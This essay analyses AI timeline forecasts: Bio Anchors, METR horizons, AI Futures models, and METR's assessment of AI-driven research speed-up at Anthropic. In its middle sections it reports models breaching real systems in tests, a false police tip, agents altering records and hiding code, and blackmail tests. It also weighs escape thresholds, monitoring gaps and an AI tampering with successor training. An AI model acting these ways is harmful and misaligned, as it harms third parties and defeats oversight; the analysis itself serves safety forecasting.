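By 2026 the Bio Anchors forecast of a date in the 2050s looked much too late. Alexander looked for the mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that the threshold hadn't been the main problem. The very high and very low estimates of the threshold roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one, based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely have changed the result.

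The larger error was in the slope. Cotra assumed, based mostly on one paper about image recognition, that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, so usable computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

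Nobody has trained the AI Cotra was describing, so nobody knows how much computation it takes or whether she found the right threshold. Alexander judged her anchors partly by how far AI still seems to have to go, and he concedes that she may just have been lucky. The corrected date of 2030 looks good mainly because it is close to what many people now expect.

Cotra revised her own forecast much earlier, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which moved her median to about 2040. One reason was that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. But she had also lowered the bar for calling an AI transformative, and had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. Both changes lower the threshold, so part of the twelve-year shift had nothing to do with the speed of progress.

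### How much horizon does a coder need?

The AI Futures Project replaced brain comparisons with METR's chart. The project's original model extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches the level required for an Automated Coder, the milestone at which a company could do without its human programmers. Each forecaster has to choose that level. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

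He settled on three years, then cut this to one in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the change to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. He was using a four-month doubling time, so on a simple exponential this change brings the milestone about six months closer.

Nobody had measured the threshold in the meantime. Kokotajlo saw what a new model could do and decided that fully replacing human coders required less capability than he had thought. That's a sensible way to update, but it depends on running the AI and finding out, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is all forecasters can do. This works tolerably for coding because companies can watch their models take over more of the job each month.

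Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a different level. It guesses that AI might start to speed up AI research substantially when it can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At a doubling time of 170 days, that level was then four years away, though the post expresses limited confidence in extending the trend that far. Redwood Research's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, shifted the forecast towards AI being useful at a lower level of capability than expected. Both forecasters therefore moved in the same direction after seeing better models.

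By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

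The threshold is less uncertain here because uplift measures almost the same thing as the milestone. If AI makes engineers 20 times as productive, most of the work no longer depends on them, so a company would sooner give up its engineers than the AI. A horizon of one year has no such obvious connection to staffing. Using the full model's median threshold of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the wait. Raising the threshold from 10 to 100 shifts the date by about 17 months, while raising it from one month to 100 years in the horizon model shifts the date by about 41 months at a four-month doubling time.

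But it's hard to tell how large the uplift is now, and Lifland and colleagues have a better idea of how large it needs to become. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4 times. The wait is 13 months if the uplift is now 4, and 44 months if it is 1.04.

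They also extended the trend in AI companies' revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. I would not rely on that agreement. In 2022, four of Cotra's six anchor estimates fell within twenty years of 2050, as did estimates from the main forecasting site and a large survey of researchers, and Alexander already suspected that people were adjusting uncertain numbers until the answer looked normal.

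All this work has gone into a threshold for replacing programmers. That threshold doesn't measure whether an AI can hide from monitors or survive on stolen computers, and nobody has an equivalent of uplift for those abilities.

### A threshold that moves

Capability is also only one of the four conditions for loss of control. The other three (disposition, opportunity and a failure to stop the system) affect how much capability is enough. An AI with broad access to a company's servers and nobody watching might need very little capability, while the same AI in a sealed, closely monitored environment might need far more.

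The threshold can therefore change while the trend line rises towards it. Suppose that escaping requires a horizon of 2,000 hours today, and that better security doubles this threshold every 7.2 months. If AI horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches the threshold in about 45 months instead of 22. If security improves as fast as AI, AI never reaches it. If companies hand out permissions carelessly, the threshold falls and AI reaches it sooner. Someone who knew today's threshold exactly would still have to predict what thousands of managers and engineers will do.

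Anthropic's 2026 incidents show how much these other conditions matter. In July the company disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and misuse filters it adds to released products. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that no model had decided to break out. Equally capable models in a properly sealed environment would not have reached real systems.

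In October Anthropic reported more cases. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* lists behaviour such as exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that in July a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the police heard about it only in October. The newspaper called this a rogue AI, but Anthropic stopped the test once it found out, so nobody had lost control.

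The delay is more worrying than the tip, because an AI that needs only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere doesn't have to hide very well if nobody checks for two months.

### Could incidents form a trend of their own?

A trend line of incident counts would be a poor measure of control because the count depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for its July disclosure, and The Next Web describes a search of 481 million transcripts. A company that never searched would report no incidents and look safer.

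The count also depends on how much people use AI. Suppose a company finds 10 incidents in a million runs one year and 30 in 10 million runs the next. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 70%. The rate may be the better guide to how the models behave, though the people whose systems get hacked will care more about the total.

New rules can also change the number of published cases. After the October report, the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, which should raise the number. Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing, which should lower it. Neither change would make the models more or less inclined to misbehave. Because companies find some incidents months later, the most recent part of any chart will also show too few incidents. For example, a chart drawn at the end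 of July would have left out the false tip.

A fairer series would run the same tests on each new model in the same environment. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person who was meant to be directing them, so that developers can measure similar failures. It also reports substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. Measured misbehaviour could therefore fall while capability rises. It might also fall because developers have trained their models on familiar situations, or because the models recognise the test.

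If perfect data showed that agents altered records in one run out of a thousand last year and one in five hundred this year, that would be a bad sign. But nobody would know what rate meant that people were about to lose control, and a single successful escape might be enough for them to lose it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on warning signs

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people may learn roughly where the threshold is before an AI crosses it. This depends on whether AI will become powerful gradually or suddenly, which is the subject of an older dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

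Christiano expects gradual progress. He argues that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it. Because many companies are competing, they will use the mediocre version as soon as it is worth anything, and everyone will see its effects. His economic test of this view is whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. If the same holds for dangerous abilities, an AI that can evade control for an hour should come before one that can do so for a year, and people could judge from the smaller escapes how close the large one is.

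He also has some evidence that steady inputs drive progress. Comparing a modern chess program with the computer champion of 1995, he found that modern algorithms would have matched the champion with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But he pointed out that the comparison changes if the goal is the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms couldn't reach it on any realistic amount of hardware.

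Yudkowsky expects thresholds, levels of ability at which an AI suddenly becomes able to do something that matters enormously. A smooth line doesn't rule these out. Water warms steadily and then boils, and people know its boiling point only because they have boiled water before. In a discussion of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, one reader accepted that the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, probably rose smoothly inside the company. To everyone else, the program suddenly seemed able to beat one of the world's best players. The reader added that one can always find some measurement afterwards that makes a straight line. A forecaster has to choose the measurement beforehand, and usually sees only the models that companies release.

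So far the measurements support Christiano. In his 2026 review, Alexander found only two clear bends in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. He found nothing like the upheaval he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. (Yudkowsky was right, though, that Cotra's median was too late.) The incidents of 2026 also fit Christiano's view, since small failures of control have come before any large one.

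It's less clear that warnings will keep coming. An AI that is nearly able to defeat its overseers may also be able to hide its failures from them, so the number of *detected* incidents could fall just as the danger grew. The Philadelphia tip was discovered slowly even though the model apparently made no effort to hide it, which suggests that overseers could miss failures a model did try to hide.

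Trend lines still narrow the range, mostly by raising its lower bound. For the shortest horizon, Cotra assumed that training on tasks lasting seconds might be enough for AGI. Alexander considers that ruled out, because AI now handles most such tasks without being AGI. Similarly, models with 27-hour horizons have not yet caused a loss of control, so that level probably isn't enough to cause one under present conditions. Each more capable model that people keep under control raises the lower bound, at least while access and oversight stay about the same, but no comparable evidence sets an upper bound.

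A forecaster can turn this into probabilities. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that the required horizon is between a work-month and a hundred work-years, with every doubling in that range equally likely, and a 20% chance that no horizon is enough. If horizons double every 3.6 months, her chance of a sufficiently capable AI is 32% by November 2028 and 80% by November 2030. If they double every seven months, it is 6% and 33%. These estimates are useful for deciding how soon to have safeguards ready, but they rest on a guessed range and leave out whether the AI would turn on people, get the chance and succeed.

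## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research?

Those probabilities depend on horizons continuing to double at a fixed pace. The pace could easily change, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If a better model makes researchers faster, its successor arrives sooner and makes them faster again. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of improving AI and progress keeps speeding up.

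Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose that every doubling of a model's capability doubles the research a company does each month. If the next doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the last one, it takes 90% as long and progress speeds up. If it needs 2.2 times as much, it takes 110% as long and progress slows down. Nobody knows the real figure precisely enough to say which of these would happen.

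### Endless doublings in three years

That difference hardly shows at first, but it comes to dominate the forecast. The table starts from the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update and gives the months needed for a given number of doublings:

| Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | Constant pace | Each takes 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 18 | 22 |
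| 10 | 23.4 | 36 | 57 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 72 | 206 |

The accelerating doublings add up to less than 36 months, however many there are. At a constant pace, there would be 10 doublings in 36 months, a thousandfold increase. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, there is time for about 7.

After three doublings, which take most of a year, the accelerating case is only one month ahead of the constant one. A month's growth at this pace lengthens the horizon by about 20%, and METR's measurements aren't nearly precise enough to detect a difference that small, even with its enlarged set of tasks. A forecaster could watch the chart for a year and still not know whether twenty doublings will take under three years, six years or seventeen.

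Formal comparisons of curves don't settle the question either. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two straight lines with a break between them predicted best. That looks more like a one-time change, probably the arrival of models that reason at length, than a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. But a loop that had only just started would be very hard to distinguish from a one-time change.

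No company could follow the accelerating curve to its end. From the 46th doubling on, each doubling would take less than a day, and developers have to train a model before an improvement makes any difference. Chips and electricity are also limited. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added training time to the AI Futures Model, which lowered its estimated chance of a very fast rise to superintelligence. Physical limits rule out an infinite horizon, but they may not slow progress early enough to be very reassuring. If the curve flattened after 15 doublings, the horizon would already have grown about 33,000-fold in 29 months.

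The feedback matters more the further away the dangerous level is. If an AI with a horizon of one work-month could defeat human control, that level is nine or ten months away whether progress accelerates, stays constant or slows down. If it takes a horizon of a hundred work-years, the wait is 27 months with acceleration, 46 at a constant pace and 87 with a slowdown. Fast feedback therefore makes it less important to know the threshold, but the forecaster then has to know the strength of the feedback, which is just as hard to measure.

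### From faster coding to faster progress

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Someone who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and those need computing power that a company can't expand quickly.

In the model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, this limit shapes the course of an intelligence explosion. AI first takes over the coding. Faster coding then helps less and less because experiments are the bottleneck, so most further gains have to come from better research taste, meaning better choices of experiment. Once AI has better taste than the best human researcher, progress depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out. If it does, each doubling takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more chips.

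In some but not all of the model's simulations, superintelligence follows within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In December 2025, Eli Lifland himself estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. The Project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

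The most useful thing to measure is how much AI is speeding up overall AI progress today. If the factor is 1.05, the feedback loop between AI and AI research has barely begun. If it's 2, the loop is already strong, and a trend line fitted to slower years will give a date that is much too late.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best attempt at that measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November.

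METR saw more of Anthropic's research than outsiders had ever seen of an AI company's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, computing power by type of work, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

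METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence for this is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that without them, someone could read the data as a single jump at the model Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. For example, if an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more, that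 year's gain is 1.9 times the usual one, even if the pace is the same before and after the jump. Further quick gains by the unreleased models make the single-jump explanation less likely, though three models aren't many.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in progress by October 2026, although it calls this guess very uncertain and other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for *training* was not the cause. Employees said that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few important contributions entirely on its own, but METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

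The report's most dramatic figure, which is also among its weakest, comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where staff said the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

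### Reasons to doubt the factor of two

METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so progress on other work may have been slower. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. In the other direction, METR mentions that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

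METR found no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of new methods would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. In eleven weeks with excellent access, METR found a speed-up but couldn't establish how long it could last, and a long-range forecast requires both.

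Readers can't check much of this and have to take METR's word for its main conclusion. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said, reasonably, that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers who wanted to go faster.

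Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. But METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and its staff had not expected a large acceleration when they began. They also disagreed about what the evidence meant. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

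Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, took the report as a sign that Anthropic had probably already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The AI Futures Project's successive forecasts show how much a date can move when it depends on this one factor.

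| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, according to the Project's model |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding in 2032, according to its new model |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027, according to all of them |

The dates for coding are medians, and "superhuman coder" was the Project's earlier name for a milestone much like AC. SAR is harder to reach, so the last change is bigger than it looks. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would be able to replace human programmers by the start of 2030. Less than three months later, he thought it would probably be able to replace the researchers as well by the end of 2027.

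*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, describes AI agents speeding up AI research until a misaligned superintelligence emerges by the end of 2027. In December, the forecasters moved their dates three to five years later, mostly because they had rebuilt their model rather than because of new evidence about AI. The new model assumed that, before AI could do all the coding, it would speed up research much less than the old one had. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI would fully automate coding within five years, but he decided this was probably wrong and largely deferred to the model.

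Some newspapers reported the change as a postponement of disaster. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said this coverage contained substantial errors. The model forecasts when AI will reach certain capabilities, so a change in its dates doesn't show that humanity's destruction has been delayed.

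The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, and by August his median was back in 2027. METR's report then contradicted the assumption that had lengthened the timelines in December, because a company whose AI couldn't yet do all the coding seemed to be getting a large speed-up from it.

### A result the model gave less than 4%

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, based on METR's figures of a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation with METR's lower and upper figures gives about 1.2 and 2.4. A 1.7-fold speed-up would put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same team had judged in August that events were moving at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

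Their own model had implied that this was unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%.

They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that reach a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
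| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. The forecasters got it by discarding more than 96% of the model's runs, but a model that was so wrong about November may also be wrong about what follows. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

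The other methods don't need the full model and still point to 2027 or 2028. But most of them use data from one company, Anthropic, and the straight line for research taste is a simplified version of the model. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of these dates will be wrong together.

A forecaster who believed the August model shouldn't have changed her estimate so much because of one report. Suppose she gives a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. She thinks METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if that were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise her 4% to 20%. To reach a probability well above 50%, she would have to trust METR's measurement much more or the August model much less. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust the model less, and they may well be right, given how many of its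 settings were guesses. That doubt is also a reason to treat the new dates as tentative, since some of them come from the same model.

They give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They again assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, though they urge companies to slow it.

### Was it the AI or the experiments?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but he changed his mind within three weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people read too much into the report.

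One of Tadepalli's objections is about the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Using a model of Greenblatt's, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth in experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, without any more help from AI. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase that growth, because it makes sense to let researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

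Experiments could explain a good part of the acceleration but probably not all of it. If the total factor is 2 and experiments account for a factor of 1.24, other causes must contribute a further factor of 1.6. If the total is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, experiments alone explain nearly all of it.

The forecast depends on which cause of the acceleration can continue. Better AI can help build still better AI, but a company that has already moved its spare chips into experiments has to wait for new chips before it can run more. An acceleration that came mostly from extra experiments would therefore be more likely to fade. This is true even if the company ran those experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, which would make AI an indirect cause of the acceleration.

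### Twelve times as fast

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of huge gains. In an earlier explainer, he found that making every researcher seven times as fast would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. He then calculated that a factor of seven would also imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree with either claim.

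OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, that implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever that model was already contributing, so 1.3 is too low as a measure of AI's total help. It's a better measure of what has changed since late 2025, the period METR was trying to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ in how much their models help.

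Someone could honestly overstate how much AI speeds up their work. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI. He was about five times as fast on that review, but not in his job as a whole. A May 2026 survey by METR separates speed from value for much the same reason. A researcher might use AI to make ten charts when she would otherwise have made only the two that mattered. She could truthfully report that she made charts five times as fast, although her project is hardly further along.

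Other evidence suggests gains of more than a few per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code can be verbose.

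Lifland and colleagues had replied to the general problem in August, arguing that if staff always exaggerate by about the same amount, their answers still show how fast the speed-up is growing. That's true, but new models excite staff, so the exaggeration could grow along with the real gains. The reported speed-up at Anthropic doubled to 12 in a few months, and it isn't clear how much of that increase was due to enthusiasm.

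Multiplying Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 for experiments and 1.12 for AI, gives 1.39. That is within METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 but slightly below the confidence interval for the index. He expects AI's real contribution to be somewhat higher than 1.12. On his account, the acceleration is real and AI contributes moderately to it. That would make superintelligence unlikely in 2027 but would not rule out an intelligence explosion a few years later.

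He also cites Google DeepMind, which many people (Tadepalli included) had written off, but which caught up on public benchmarks with its newest Gemini models. If AI assistance already decided who was ahead, the companies with the best internal models should have been widening their lead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. It could also have caught up partly because its researchers had good AI to work with, since a company doesn't need the very best model to benefit. So the comeback is evidence against a permanent lead for one company, but weaker evidence about how fast the whole field is moving.

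### After AI takes over AI research

Tadepalli's most basic objection is that a Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't show that superintelligence was close, even if METR and the AI Futures Project are right that a company will have one by the end of 2027. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because it happens on computers and many of its results are easy to score. An AI that is superb at it might still need data from hospitals, laboratories or negotiations before it could match the best experts there, and better software can't always shorten the time it takes to collect that data.

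As Tadepalli says, METR's report contains no evidence on whether AI that automates its own research will go on to master everything else. People who expected AI to stall somewhere in between can accept every number in the report and keep their view. The AI Futures Project admits that its model translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly".

The best reply is that better researchers also find ways around data shortages. A company with thousands of automated researchers could have many of them work on helping models learn from fewer examples, or on building simulations. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

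The shortage of data is a weaker objection for rogue AI than for superintelligence. An AI that could design its own successors would have to be extremely good with computers, and it would work inside the company, near the models and the machines that run them. It might be able to tamper with its successor's training or copy itself elsewhere even if it were still bad at medicine or negotiation. The shortage could therefore delay TED-AI by a decade but delay rogue AI much less.

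### Twenty per cent or more than fifty

By late 2026, even some sceptics of short timelines gave an intelligence explosion a substantial chance. Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, put the chance of one before 2029 at 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

Those figures are closer together than the two camps' argument might suggest. One piece of evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would turn odds of one to four into even odds. A second independent assessment at another company might be strong enough if it found the same speed-up and ruled out experiment compute as the cause. If it found a speed-up of only 1.1 times, Kokotajlo would have good reason to move towards Erdil's estimate.

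The gap matters even less in practice. If one engineer gave a building a 20% chance of collapsing within about two years and another gave it 50%, people would consider it unsafe on either estimate. The comparison is imperfect because an intelligence explosion isn't itself a loss of control, but an explosion would leave people much less time to notice and fix problems in the systems involved.

Paul Christiano went further in 2026 and warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover requires all four conditions, so this is a stronger warning than any date for SAR. But "possible" doesn't specify a probability, and someone could put the chance of a takeover at a few per cent and still think it well worth warning about.

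The warning is notable because Christiano has long argued that AI will become powerful gradually, with smaller failures before any large one. Even if he is right about the order, people could have very little time. Suppose twenty doublings separate today's AI from one that could take over. At a constant 3.6 months each, the last ten take three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the last ten take about eight months. The smaller failures would still come first, but companies and governments would have less than a quarter of the time to understand them and act.

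## How much do surprise breakthroughs decide the timing?

The forecasts so far extrapolate from the kind of progress that AI companies are already making. A new idea could abruptly bring the dates forward, or the dates could slip by decades if AI still needs an idea that nobody has. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can tell which will happen, and they cite atomic energy and flight as examples.

### Moonshine and flying machines

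In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of getting useful energy from splitting atoms "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of a way to release that energy. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could split another nucleus, and the reaction would keep itself going.

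The story is a little too neat. Szilard later remembered only that it happened between August and October. He also had only half of the idea, because he didn't know of any element that behaved this way. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on beryllium, which turned out not to work, and on clumps of neutrons that nobody had observed. A sensible physicist who read it could have dismissed it.

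The missing half was nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, which chemists discovered in late 1938. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. When a colleague asked him about chain reactions in 1939, he answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a chance of about 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Szilard had seen a possible route in a day, but a working reaction took nine years. Some of that delay was avoidable. Szilard had wanted to test every element in turn and thought £2,000 would pay for it, but the physicists he approached weren't enthusiastic.

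Wilbur Wright misjudged how soon his own invention would arrive. In 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding experiments, he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for a very long time. The brothers flew in December 1903. The online material for If Anyone Builds It gives his estimate as a thousand years, while an earlier essay by Yudkowsky gives it as fifty. Fifty is more likely to be right, since Wilbur gave that number himself in a 1908 speech.

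About two months earlier, the *New York Times* had suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. It based this estimate on how long evolution would need to give wings to a bird that started without any. This was an early biological anchor, and a much worse one than Cotra's.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky built a general argument on these cases in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people don't react because they don't want to look panicky. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows they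 can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that there would be many signs of AGI's approach, all open to argument, but nothing that would work like a fire alarm.

He claims that a technology often still looks decades away five years before it arrives, even to leading scientists and sometimes to the people who will build it. Someone who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. Most experts also judge by what they know themselves, although the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, and by how hard the work is with today's tools, although next year's will be better.

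If Yudkowsky is right, expert pessimism is weak evidence that a technology is far off. Suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when a technology is decades away, and 80% of the time when it is less than five years away. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of arriving within five years should lower that to 18% after hearing them. This doesn't suggest that the technology is close, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He points out that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

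Yudkowsky tried to test how well experts could predict AI progress. At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. Two people answered. One said a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new result reached up to 70% on the puzzles, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that such predictions are shaky. But models didn't pass 80% until 2019, so both of these specific predictions seem to have held, the second one narrowly.

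### Breakthroughs that came late

People retell the stories of Rutherford and Wright because the experts were so badly wrong. Nobody remembers an engineer who correctly predicted in 1901 that some machine was fifty years away. Stories chosen this way can show that a sudden arrival is possible, but not how common it is.

AI researchers have also often expected progress sooner than it came. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the summer of 1956. They thought that about ten people could make a significant advance that summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form abstract concepts. It took more than sixty years to build machines that used language well.

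Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem prediction took 68 if "important" means a theorem like those AI proved in 2026.

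These failures fit Yudkowsky's argument better than they might seem to, because they suggest that the people who work most closely on a technology can expect it either too early or too late.

### Ten big jumps in 38 trends

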